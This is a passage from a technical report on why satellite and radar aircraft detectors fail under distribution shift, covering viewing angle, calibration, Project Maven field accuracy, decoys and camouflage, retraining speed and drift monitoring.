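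Matthew's results deserve little weight. Even the home detectors scored only 1.5 to 3.7, and Al-Emadi and colleagues suspect faulty labels. With scores that low, rounding alone can shift the percentage by several points.

### Did pretraining help the two text-based detectors?

A detector built on a model pretrained on millions of varied images might depend less on any one region. In the distribution shift section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Xie, Kumar and colleagues argued that pretraining on large, varied data was a particularly promising way to keep accuracy on new distributions. They also warned that it might not help against misleading correlations or changes over time.

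RWDS gives some support to the idea that broader pretraining helps. Grounding DINO scored highest in all three climate zones, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, and GLIP's scores dropped least between the two. Grounding DINO extends DINO with text input and text-based pretraining, so comparing these two models is the most informative. On tropical images, DINO scored 11.0 in-distribution and 5.6 out-of-distribution, while Grounding DINO scored 12.9 and 7.5.

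But by the standard of Taori and colleagues, what matters is whether the away scores are higher than the home scores predict. A straight line fitted to the four detectors without text predicts the following away scores for the other two:

| Detector | Test images | Predicted away score | Actual away score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | Tropical | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Grounding DINO | Temperate | 7.0 | 7.1 |
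| GLIP | Tropical | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| GLIP | Temperate | 4.5 | 5.4 |

Three of the four results are about a point higher than predicted, which suggests a modest gain in robustness. The prediction is rough because DINO is the only one of the four reference detectors with a home score above 8.2, so it largely determines the slope. Design differences may also contribute. Even with this gain, Grounding DINO lost more than 40% on both zones.

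### Typing the class name instead of retraining

Grounding DINO and GLIP are open-vocabulary detectors. They compare regions of an image with a typed description, so a user can ask for a "cargo plane" without collecting labelled examples. Al-Emadi and colleagues retrained them on satellite images before testing them. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, Tsourveloudis (2026) tested five such detectors without this retraining. The test used 3,592 aerial and satellite images, containing 86,558 objects in 80 classes, from four datasets including xView.

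The best detector, OWLv2, found 24.7% of the objects, and 31.3% of its detections were right, for an F1 of 27.6%. Grounding DINO found 218 objects, or 0.25%, when it received all 80 class names at once. These detectors learned mainly from photographs taken on the ground, which show features that overhead images lack, such as a car's wheels or the front of a building.

Tsourveloudis then gave Grounding DINO only the names of the classes present in each image, about three on average. When it searched for them one at a time, it found 3,409 objects, and F1 rose from 0.5% to 7.4%. Tsourveloudis concludes that confusion between overlapping class names is the main obstacle. The names matter, but the detector still missed 96% of the objects when given only the correct classes, so most of the misses must have another cause.

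Some of the missed objects may be due to the pipeline's settings. It discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.35, and confidence often falls on unfamiliar images. In the one-at-a-time search, 60% of the remaining boxes were correct, so a lower cut-off might have found many more objects without adding too many false detections. When two boxes of the same class had an IoU above 0.1, the pipeline also removed the one with lower confidence. Two neighbouring boxes 60 pixels square reach an IoU of 0.11 when they overlap by only 12 pixels, which can happen when aircraft park close together at an angle. The filter would then delete a correct detection.

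Changing the wording didn't solve the problem. Using synonyms lowered F1, and putting "Aerial view of" before each name raised precision to 93% but cut recall to 2.3%.

Results also varied greatly by image source. Tsourveloudis reports that the detector LLMDet had an F1 of 0.53 on DIOR, a dataset with fairly large, well-separated objects, and 0.12 on FAIR1M, which has dense scenes and finely divided classes. The plotted scores are cumulative across datasets, so the score on FAIR1M alone may be even lower.

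The overall scores may underestimate performance for an analyst watching an airfield, who would type one or two object names instead of 80 and look for aircraft, which are bigger and more distinctive than most objects in this test. The scores still show that the pretraining behind Grounding DINO's lead in RWDS was useful only as a starting point for training on labelled overhead images.

### Models pretrained on satellite images

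Pretraining on satellite images should avoid the problem of the overhead view. Developers have pretrained many models this way. These are usually called Earth-observation or geospatial foundation models, and users train them further for particular tasks. SARATR-X, the radar model in the background experiments, is a related case, but it gained no advantage on new scenes.

In *REOBench*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested eight of these models as the basis of a detector. They trained each detector on the DIOR dataset, then added twelve kinds of damage to its test images, including haze, cloud, blur and changes of scale. Average mAP fell by 5.5 to 8.5 points (9% to 12%) from clean scores of 60 to 71. Changes of scale caused the largest loss for seven of the eight, so a detector may lose accuracy when moved to a satellite with a different resolution.

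On damaged images, the large version of a model called RemoteCLIP scored 64.0 in detection and the small version scored 54.9. Both lost about 9% of their clean scores. Li, Tao and colleagues report that larger models lost more in detection, which is true in points, since the large version lost 6.2 and the small one 5.5. These results give a user no reason to prefer the small model.

The pretraining method also mattered less than expected. Models pretrained to match images with text were much more robust to image damage than models pretrained to fill in hidden patches, but mainly when labeling whole scenes. In detection, the two groups lost similar amounts. *REOBench* doesn't show whether pretraining on satellite images makes a detector more robust, since all eight had it. It also tests changes in image quality, not location, so its 9% to 12% loss isn't an estimate of the loss in a new region.

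*EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tests more directly whether broader pretraining helps. It compares eight geospatial foundation models with general-purpose vision models and with models trained only on labelled data for the task, across 11 tasks and five kinds of shift, including new places, times, scales and sensors. The geospatial models performed around 20% worse out of distribution than in distribution (15–20% in an earlier abstract), whatever their size, design or pretraining. They were about as robust as the general-purpose models and even the models with no broader pretraining.

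The 20% loss is an average over different tasks, so it can't be compared directly with the 42% or 46% that Grounding DINO lost between climate zones. Some of it may also reflect harder test images, because Doerksen and Kerner pair datasets from different sources. The comparison between kinds of model is more reliable because it used the same dataset pairs for every model. It is evidence against the idea that pretraining on images from more of the Earth is enough to prevent the loss.

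*GeoCrossBench*, which tests transfer to satellites with different colour bands, partly supports this, since even the best remote-sensing models did no better than general-purpose ones. However, Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) tested a range of pretrained models on five environmental tasks and found that pretraining tended to improve robustness when training data were limited. A developer with six labelled MiG-29s also has limited data, but none of the five tasks involved aircraft.

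No model in *EarthShift* was best on every kind of shift. When the models were fully retrained for each task, each of the top three led on one or two kinds. Overall rank is therefore little help in choosing a pretrained model for an aircraft detector. Developers should test the candidates on labelled airfields that differ from the training set in the same way the new airfields will.

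## A change of viewing angle and a model that stayed confident

A new airfield can also bring a new camera angle, because satellites rarely pass directly over the place an analyst wants to see. In 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test in which a target-recognition program failed when the camera angle changed. The program was correct about 25% of the time, but its confidence was about 90%.

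### The Air Force test

Defense One, a US military news site, reported Simpson's remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The experimental program first received data from one sensor, which viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from nearly overhead. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

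Simpson's published remarks leave out the number of images, the type of model and how the Air Force measured confidence. If the program got 5 of 20 images right, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 11% and 47%, a range that would narrow to between 22% and 28% with 250 right out of 1,000. The 90% could be the program's average confidence score on the new images, as Simpson's wording suggests, or its accuracy on the old ones. In the second case, the Air Force would have been relying on an outdated test result, and the program's confidence scores might not have been too high.

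The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell from the test how much the new angle hurt performance. A program that had learned to mark one missile per image would find only 25% of the missiles in images that contain four, even if the new angle didn't make them harder to find. Simpson described an experiment and didn't mention any operational use, although Air Force Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions".

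In the same Defense One report, Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, attributes such failures to training data with too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Armed forces often have many overhead images and few of any other kind, and they can't easily photograph another country's missiles from new angles. In Simpson's example, by contrast, the program had apparently been trained without any overhead views.

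### What a change of angle costs by itself

A radar experiment by Shaya isolates the effect of viewing angle. It uses ATRNet-STAR's airborne images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken at depression angles (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three angles and tested them on the angles left out. Each network trained on a total of 230 images per vehicle type, regardless of how many angles they came from.

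Mean accuracy was about 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Random guessing would give 2.5%. The table shows the networks trained at a single angle. The figures in brackets come from held-out images at that angle.

| Training angle | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | (88.0%) | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
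| 30° | 58.5% | (87.8%) | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | (89.2%) | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | (82.8%) |

Shaya puts the average drop in accuracy at 15 to 20 points for each 15° between the training and test angles, but the drop varies widely. For a fixed test angle, moving the training angle another 15° away lowered accuracy by 8 to 33 points. Networks trained at 30° did well at 45°, and vice versa, but none got more than 42% right at 60° without training images from that angle.

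Geometry explains why the images differ so much. On flat ground, a vehicle 3 metres tall casts a radar shadow 11.2 metres long at 15° and 1.7 metres long at 60°. Radar also places each echo according to its distance. The top of the vehicle is closer to the radar than the base, so it appears shifted towards the radar, by 0.8 metres at 15° and 5.2 metres at 60°. Shaya suggests that these effects change fastest at steep angles, which would explain the poor results at 60°. The shift in metres does change fastest at steep angles, but shadow length changes most between 15° and 30°.

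The lowest scores are close to Simpson's 25%, but this is probably a coincidence. Shaya's networks chose among 40 vehicle types, and nobody has published the options the Air Force program had.

### Why extra training angles didn't help

With a 15° gap, mean accuracy was 57.9% for networks with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. Every network trained on 230 images per type, so those with two angles had only 115 from each and those with three had about 77.

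Training only on images taken at 30° gave 71.0% accuracy on test images taken at 45°. Replacing half of the training images with images from 60° gave 71.3%, so the new images were about as useful as the 30° images they replaced. Replacing half with images from 15°, which is farther from the test angle, lowered accuracy to 63.9%.

If each angle added its own 230 images, the network would still have all the images from the nearest angle, plus those from the others. Extra angles might then help, although Shaya didn't test this. They could still do harm if the new images showed only some of the vehicle types, as in the earlier experiment with missing types. A developer who can label only a fixed number of images should choose most of them from near the angle at which the model will be used.

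Cutting a satellite scene into more tiles adds images and buildings but few new viewing angles. *LoDEOT* (2026), a study of building outlines in slanted satellite images, points to a dataset whose Chinese images all came from 13 scenes.

### Buildings photographed at a slant

The best-known optical counterpart, *SpaceNet MVOI* (Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2019), concerns buildings. It used 27 images of the same 665 square kilometres around Atlanta, which one satellite took within five minutes in December 2009, so the buildings, season and position of the sun were practically the same in every image. The views ranged from 7.8° to 54° off-nadir, meaning away from straight down. Slanted views matter in emergencies. After Hurricane Maria, the first clear high-resolution public image of San Juan was 51.9° off-nadir.

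The table gives F1 scores for TernausNet, a network that marks which pixels belong to buildings, on parts of the city it had not trained on.

| Test images | Trained on near-overhead views | Trained on the same range of angles | Trained on all angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25° off-nadir | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 25° to 40° | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 40° and above | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The network trained on near-overhead views almost stopped working on the most slanted ones, with its score falling from 0.59 to 0.04. A network trained on very slanted views reached only 0.27 on the same images, so roughly 0.32 of the drop comes from harder images and 0.23 from the lack of suitable training data.

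Unlike in Shaya's experiment, each range of angles here had its own images. The network trained on all of them came within 0.05 of the specialist on very slanted views and did slightly better on near-overhead ones. But it had seen every range of angles in training, so this doesn't show how it would do at a new one.

Slanted images are also coarser, at up to 1.67 metres per pixel compared with 0.46 metres near the vertical. Weir and colleagues reduced every image to 1.67 metres and trained again on all angles. Average F1 fell only from 0.43 to 0.41, so coarseness explains little of that network's difficulty with slanted views. They didn't report the same check for the network trained only on near-overhead images, none of which were coarse. Compass direction also mattered. Topcoder's *The Challenge Defined*, a summary of a public contest on the same images, describes trouble with south-facing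 views, where shadows hid many building features.

Part of the loss may not apply to aircraft. The building labels mark where each building meets the ground, but in a slanted image the roof appears shifted from that position. At 45°, the roof of a building 10 metres tall shifts by 10 metres, or 20 pixels in these images, and most of the buildings are about 25 pixels across or smaller. For a building 25 pixels across, a perfect outline of the visible roof would have an IoU of about 0.11 with the label and count as wrong. Annotators usually draw aircraft boxes around what they can see, so the boxes match where the aircraft appear in the image.

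Newer methods for buildings deal with this by predicting the roof and its offset from the ground separately. *DragOSM* (2025), which starts from old map outlines and moves them into place, reports F1 scores for roofs and footprints that differ by only 0.95%.

Whether an overhead view is easy or hard also seems to depend on training. In *RSLiveBench-UAV*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on drone images of vehicles, with tasks such as naming a car's make and judging the weather. All 12 models they compared did worse as the camera tilted from 30° to straight down, and the strongest, GPT-6 Astra, lost 11.8 points. But *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) found that specialised drone detectors did better looking straight down, where objects hide each other less. General-purpose models have probably learned mostly from photographs taken near the ground, so a vertical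 view is unusual for them.

### Why confidence can survive the change

A network learns its confidence from the same training as its answers. The loss falls when the network gives a high probability to the correct label of a training image. Because the loss is computed only on training images, training does nothing to lower the network's confidence on images from other angles.

Suppose a network tells cars from trucks in radar images by the length of their shadows. At a depression angle of 30°, a car 1.5 metres tall casts a shadow of 2.6 metres, and a truck 3 metres tall casts one of 5.2 metres. The network might learn the rule

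log-odds of "truck" = 2 × (shadow length in metres − 3.9)

Both vehicles then get the right label with 93% confidence. At 60°, the truck's shadow is only 1.7 metres long, and the rule labels it a car with 99% confidence. The car's shadow also shrinks, so the rule still labels it a car, with more than 99% confidence. With equal numbers of cars and trucks, accuracy falls to 50% while confidence rises.

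In this example, the model's confidence rises with an image's distance from the boundary between the two classes. Images from a new angle can lie farther from the boundary than any training image did, so confidence can stay high. They can also lie close to it, and then confidence would fall.

### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence departs from accuracy. To compute it, a developer sorts predictions into groups with similar confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences:

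ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. Suppose a classifier labels 100 aircraft. For 60 of them its confidence averages 90%, but only 45 labels (75%) are right, a gap of 0.15. For the other 40 its confidence averages 60% and 24 labels (60%) are right, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

If Simpson's 90% was the program's average confidence on the new images, its ECE was at least 0.65. But a low ECE doesn't make a program useful. A program that was right 25% of the time and always reported 25% confidence would have an ECE of 0, but its confidence scores wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

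A small change of angle may leave calibration intact. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, measured an ECE of 0.011 for an ordinary network on MSTAR, the older set of radar images of military vehicles. Their test pooled images from two angles, one 2° from the training angle and the other at 30°. Judging by Shaya's image counts for the same dataset, only about 300 of the 3,502 test images came from 30°, so the result is weak evidence about larger changes.

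### Calibration of models for satellite images

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues published a broader study of calibration, *Beyond Accuracy*, in August 2026. They compared 16 image models: eight pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven on everyday photographs, and one untrained baseline. They trained a simple classifier on top of each model to label whole scenes, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. The study doesn't cover aircraft detection or changes in viewing angle.

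| Test images | Mean accuracy, all 16 models | ECE, satellite pretraining | ECE, everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 66% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, level 3 | 15% | 0.69 | 0.43 |

Nearly all the calibration errors were overconfidence. Confidence fell, but much less than accuracy. The ECE values imply that average confidence was at most about 69% at cloud level 3 and 65% at level 5, while accuracy fell from 34% to 15%. Low accuracy is expected at level 5, where cloud covers the whole image, but a well-calibrated model would have had much lower confidence.

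Models pretrained on satellite images were more overconfident than those pretrained on photographs at every level of every type of image damage. Lehmann and colleagues found that damaging the images changed the satellite models' internal features less, which may have kept their confidence high. The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation. The two groups of models also differ in design and size, and one satellite model, Panopticon, had equally stable features but made few overconfident errors.

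A model's ECE on clean images barely predicted how well calibrated it would be under cloud. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a network's raw scores by a constant fitted on clean images, didn't help. In the shadow example, a constant that lowered the 93% to 90% would lower the 98.7% for the wrong prediction only to 97.5%. For the satellite models at cloud level 3, ECE was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, which estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

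*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) instead changes training by filtering out fine detail, on the theory that shifts mainly affect such detail. This may work better for noise than for a new viewing angle, which changes an object's whole outline.

Passing the least confident answers to an analyst is a safeguard that works on clean images. But as the damage grew more severe, setting aside the least confident 10% barely improved accuracy on the rest, because too many wrong answers had high confidence. Shaya suggests passing an image to an analyst when its angle is far from the training angles. This avoids the problem because it relies on the recorded angle instead of the model's confidence.

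## Project Maven: snow, disguised bombers and the speed of retraining

The Air Force program that failed on overhead views was an experiment, but Project Maven, which the US Defense Department set up in April 2017, has put similar software into military operations. Its first models found people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. In 2020 the project also began training models on satellite photographs, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on the project.

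Maven now refers to both the models and a platform that displays their output. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the platform as a map that combines the models' detections with radar, intercepted signals and other intelligence. One US command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A commander may learn from another source about a tank that the image model missed. The accuracy figures below are for the models alone.

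### Six updates in eight days

People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for Maven's first training sets. Allen (2017) explains in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the models needed this much data to cope with different altitudes, resolutions and viewing angles. The team trained the models on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East.

Project Maven first deployed its software in December 2017, on video from a small drone called ScanEagle. A few days into the trials, the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). The team updated it six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose to around 80%.

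Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, said the location differed from the training video, with more scrub, for example, or fewer buildings, or animals missing from the video. He considered the first five days of a deployment essential for refining a model. Analysts corrected the software when it misnamed objects, and it learned from the corrections.

The gain is hard to interpret because nobody has published how much local video went into each update, or whether the 60% and 80% were measured on the same scenes. If the later video was easier, part of the improvement didn't come from retraining. There is also no published score for the archived video, so we don't know how much accuracy fell with the move to a new place.

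In Manson's account, as Kraus recounts it, the team first deployed the models to Somalia, where special operators found them useless and disconnected them. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the detection boxes flickered on and off because the software processed each video frame separately. The project then sent someone who understood the analysts' work, and the analysts gradually began using the models again. During one live raid, a model detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

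Government Executive placed the trials at an undisclosed site in the Middle East, so the two accounts may describe different deployments. They may also use different measures. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software correctly identifies 80 of them but also draws 100 boxes around rocks and animals. That is 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of the software's 180 boxes are wrong. An official could truthfully report the 80% figure even though the operators, who had to look at every box, switched the software off.

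### From desert to jungle and snow

Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that the models eventually became good enough in desert conditions, but that their accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of her book, gives a success rate of 70% for Afghanistan, which would make the loss about 40 percentage points. The background changed from dusty yellow to green, but the objects changed too, so the jungle may not explain the whole loss.

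After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to the Ukrainians. The models failed to recognise tanks, and they failed to recognise objects in snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage. Manson puts the detection scores at 10% to 30%.

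The US military collected new satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the models. Manson described this as overnight work in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), but she told The Wire China that the scores took time to recover. Probably a single round of training took a night, but the models needed many rounds.

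According to Kraus, the corps solved some early technical problems and was frequently passing on locations by May. On its busiest day it sent 267 locations. The snow had melted by then, so some of the improvement may have come from the weather.

### Soldiers at 84%, software at 60%

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a Bloomberg report, which other outlets have summarised differently. York (2024), in the Kyiv Independent's *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, writes that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same 84% and 60%, but for "objects" in tests. It reports a lower success rate outside deserts, which dominate the training data, but doesn't mention snow.

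The figures probably come from a magazine story that Manson wrote after the 18th Airborne Corps showed her the system. Neither summary gives the number of images or indicates whether soldiers and software looked at the same ones. "Correctly identify" could mean either finding a tank in a wide scene or naming a vehicle that someone has already found, and the second task is usually much easier.

The most important missing number is the soldiers' score in snow. If it fell from 84% to 54% on the same images, the soldiers and the software both lost 30 points, and harder images could explain the whole loss. If the soldiers stayed near 84%, the software's lack of snowy training images would be the more likely cause. The recovery after retraining in Ukraine supports the training explanation, though the change of season weakens that evidence. Manson says the Maven team long struggled to judge its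 models, partly because it had no human baseline.

A model that is less accurate than a soldier can still be useful because it can search far more ground. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Software that finds 60% of the tanks in all those images will find many in places nobody would have looked. However, analysts also have to spend time on wrong detections, and the Bloomberg figures, as summarised, don't include a rate for those.

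Newer accounts give few accuracy figures. The US military began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships and has since demonstrated a model that recognises a Chinese destroyer. Manson reports that accuracy is still well below what the military wants. On drone boats with a single camera, even a splash of seawater on the lens can interrupt tracking.

Officials have mostly published counts for the war with Iran that began in February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, and US officials who said Maven Smart System helped choose priorities. The total doesn't show how many of those targets an image model found, or how many of its detections people rejected.

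### Tyres on wings and aircraft painted on tarmac

People can also change how an aircraft looks on purpose. In 2023 Russia began laying car tyres on the wings and bodies of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) shows satellite images of the tyres, and of Tu-95 outlines painted on the tarmac beside a real bomber.

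Ukrainian drones had repeatedly attacked the base, and some observers thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft. The War Zone thought it more likely that Russia wanted to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored images of their targets. Ukraine had recently received or developed missiles with infrared cameras that may work this way.

At a public event in September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above once there are tyres on its wings (transcript, CSIS, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024). She called this the classic unclassified example.

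The War Zone presented Moore's remark as US confirmation of Russia's motive, but in that passage she mentioned neither Russia nor missiles. Her job gave her good reason to know of such failures, so her remark is evidence that the problem exists. But she gave no measurements, so we don't know which models had difficulty or how many aircraft they missed.

Missile seekers also work differently from satellite detectors. A seeker views one target in infrared during the last part of a flight and compares it with a stored library. A satellite detector searches a wide area from above, often in visible light, for anything that resembles its training examples. A covering that changes an aircraft's heat pattern might disrupt one and hardly affect the other, so we could infer little about satellite detectors from evidence that tyres defeated a missile.

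Tyres would tend to make a detector miss real aircraft, which lowers its recall, and painted outlines would tend to make it report false ones, which lowers its precision. Suppose a base has ten bombers, and a detector finds five of them and also marks five painted outlines as bombers. Precision and recall are both 50%, but the detector reports the correct total of ten, so an analyst who tracked only the total would not notice the errors.

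The tyres cause covariate shift. A painted outline does too, if the image is sharp enough to distinguish paint from metal. Otherwise it causes concept shift, and no amount of retraining on single images of that kind would enable a model to tell painted outlines from real aircraft.

### How an opponent's changes differ from the weather

Snow doesn't adapt to a detector, so a developer who retrains the model on snowy images can expect most of the gain to last into the next winter, but an opponent who learns that a disguise has stopped working can replace it. Gregory Allen, who hosted the CSIS event, made a comparison with self-driving cars. Stop signs will still be red next week, he said, but a colleague who studies the war in Ukraine had told him that Russian tactics change weekly. Allen had warned in 2017 that adversaries would keep looking for weaknesses in military AI.

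The difference can be written as two training problems. Let R_Q(f) be the expected loss of model f on images from distribution Q. With a natural shift, the developer looks for the model with the lowest loss on one new distribution:

min_f R_Q(f)

With an opponent, the distribution depends on the model, because the opponent chooses whichever available appearance causes the greatest loss:

min_f max_{Q ∈ A} R_Q(f)

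A is the set of appearances the opponent can produce. It is limited because ground crews have other work and the bomber must still be able to fly. The formula describes a worst case in which the opponent knows what the model will output for every appearance in A, whereas in practice an opponent has to guess.

A test score also goes out of date faster for disguised bombers than for snow. Suppose a retrained detector finds 90% of the bombers with tyres on their wings in held-out images. That is a fair estimate for next month only if the bombers still have tyres on their wings, and the people disguising them may switch methods once the detector works. A test score on snowy images has a similar limit, but snow doesn't change in response to the detector.

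Moore described a hypothetical case in which a team spends six months teaching a model to recognise aircraft with tyres on their wings, and the opponent puts something else on the wings the next day. This assumes that the opponent quickly finds out the disguise has failed. A successful strike might reveal this, but a correct detection in a satellite image usually wouldn't. Without that information, an opponent may keep a useless disguise for months or drop one that still works. Neither Moore nor The War Zone describes a case in which Russia changed a disguise because a model had learned to recognise it.

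### How quickly a model has to catch up

A simple calculation shows why the delay matters. Suppose a detector finds 80% of aircraft after retraining but only 30% after each change in their appearance. If the appearance changes every T days and retraining takes D days, with D less than T, average recall is

30% + 50% × (1 − D/T)

If retraining takes as long as the interval between changes, or longer, each new model arrives too late and recall stays at 30%.

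| Time to retrain | New appearance every week | Every month | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 73% | 78% | 80% |
| 8 days | 30% | 67% | 79% |
| 90 days | 30% | 30% | 68% |
| 180 days | 30% | 30% | 55% |

If appearances change yearly, a six-month delay in retraining leaves the detector at its worst for about half the time, and if they change monthly, even a 90-day delay makes retraining pointless. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that every new appearance makes earlier training worthless. An opponent with only a few disguises would have to reuse them, and a model still trained on the old examples might recognise them.

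Maven's regular development cycle with the 18th Airborne Corps lasted 90 days, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors. Some fixes could happen faster. When soldiers noticed that a model was doing worse as the weather changed, they worked directly with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched off models when they saw accuracy fall. That takes no new training data, but it leaves them without the model's help. They also have to notice the problem first, which is harder when the model misses an aircraft than when it draws a wrong box, because a miss leaves no mark on the screen.

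Training may be a small part of the delay. A drone can record hours of local video in a day, while a satellite has to pass over the site, and an optical satellite also needs daylight and clear sky. People then have to label the images. Training one Maven model might take 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At a minute per image, ten people could label those in about two working days, if they did it well. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's first labellers, volunteers from the armed services, were inconsistent, and that some were so fed up that they wrote expletives on the images. The developers must also test the new model, and accreditation can add to the delay.

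For a disguised bomber, images are more likely to be in short supply than labour. Photographing twelve bombers once a day would take more than two years to yield 10,000 examples. A model that already recognises the bomber should need far fewer to learn its new appearance, so it is important to choose them well.

As a remedy, Moore proposed letting analysts retrain models themselves, using tools that require little or no programming. Central Command selected five of the roughly 100 companies that applied to take part in an experiment called Desert Sentry. It planned to give their models to five groups of users in October 2024 and bar the companies from helping, to test whether users could manage without an engineer. Moore said the idea might prove wrong.

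Even if the tools are easy to use, analysts can label only the aircraft they notice. They can see and correct a wrong label on the screen, but nothing alerts them when a disguise makes the model miss an aircraft. If the analyst misses it too and the image goes into the next training set, the model learns to treat the disguised aircraft as background, much as the radar detectors of Xiao and colleagues learned from unlabelled aircraft to ignore unfamiliar types. Someone therefore has to keep checking images of known bases where the model found nothing.

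## Detecting drift without fresh labels: three monitoring tools tested on aerial images

Few organisations have enough analysts to check a detector's output by hand for every image of every airfield. Without labels for the new images, nobody can calculate precision or recall on them. A detector that found 90% of aircraft in its last test may find only 50% at an airfield under its first snow, and analysts can't tell this from the list of detections alone.

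Monitoring software therefore relies on the images, the features a network computes from them, and the network's output, none of which need labels. A drift detector is a statistical test that compares such data with reference data and raises an alarm when they differ. In November 2026, Almansour and Tonguz tested three open-source collections of monitoring tools, Alibi-Detect, NannyML and PyTorch-OOD, on aerial images.

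### From images to an alarm

A developer first sets aside reference images from the conditions the model was trained for. DataEval's *Uncertainty-Based Drift Detection*, part of the documentation for a data-checking software library, recommends keeping these separate from the training images, because models are usually more confident on those.

The software then runs each image through a network and records the numbers computed just before the network's final answer. These numbers, called features, summarise the image. ResNet-18, a common small network, produces 512 features for a tile 512 pixels square, which has 786,432 colour values. OpenTeams' *dataeval Shift Tutorial* monitors object-detection datasets using features from a separate, pretrained image classifier.

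The software collects new images until it has a window of, for example, 64 tiles. A statistical test then compares their features with those of the reference images and gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. If the p-value is below a chosen limit, often 0.05, the software raises an alarm.

### Comparing one feature at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the values of a single feature. For any value z, let F(z) be the share of images whose feature is z or less. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

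D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose a feature has the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on five reference tiles and 3, 4.5, 6, 7 and 8 on five new ones. Four of the five reference tiles (80%) have a value of 4 or less, but only one of the five new tiles (20%) does. The gap is 0.6, and no value gives a larger gap, so D = 0.6.

A gap that large would occur by chance about 36% of the time with so few tiles, but less than once in a million times with 50 tiles on each side.

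Testing many features also produces false alarms. If the software tests 512 features at a significance threshold of 0.05 each, about 26 will appear to have shifted even when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0001 here. Seldon's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov*, the Alibi-Detect documentation for this test, also describes a less strict option that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the flagged features.

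The Bonferroni correction makes small windows much less sensitive. With a large reference set, a window of 16 images triggers an alarm only if at least one of the 512 features shows a gap of roughly 0.55, compared with about 0.28 for a window of 64.

The Cramér–von Mises test is similar but adds up the squared gaps over all values instead of taking the largest. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* recommends it for slow, diffuse changes, such as those from an ageing sensor.

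### Comparing all features together

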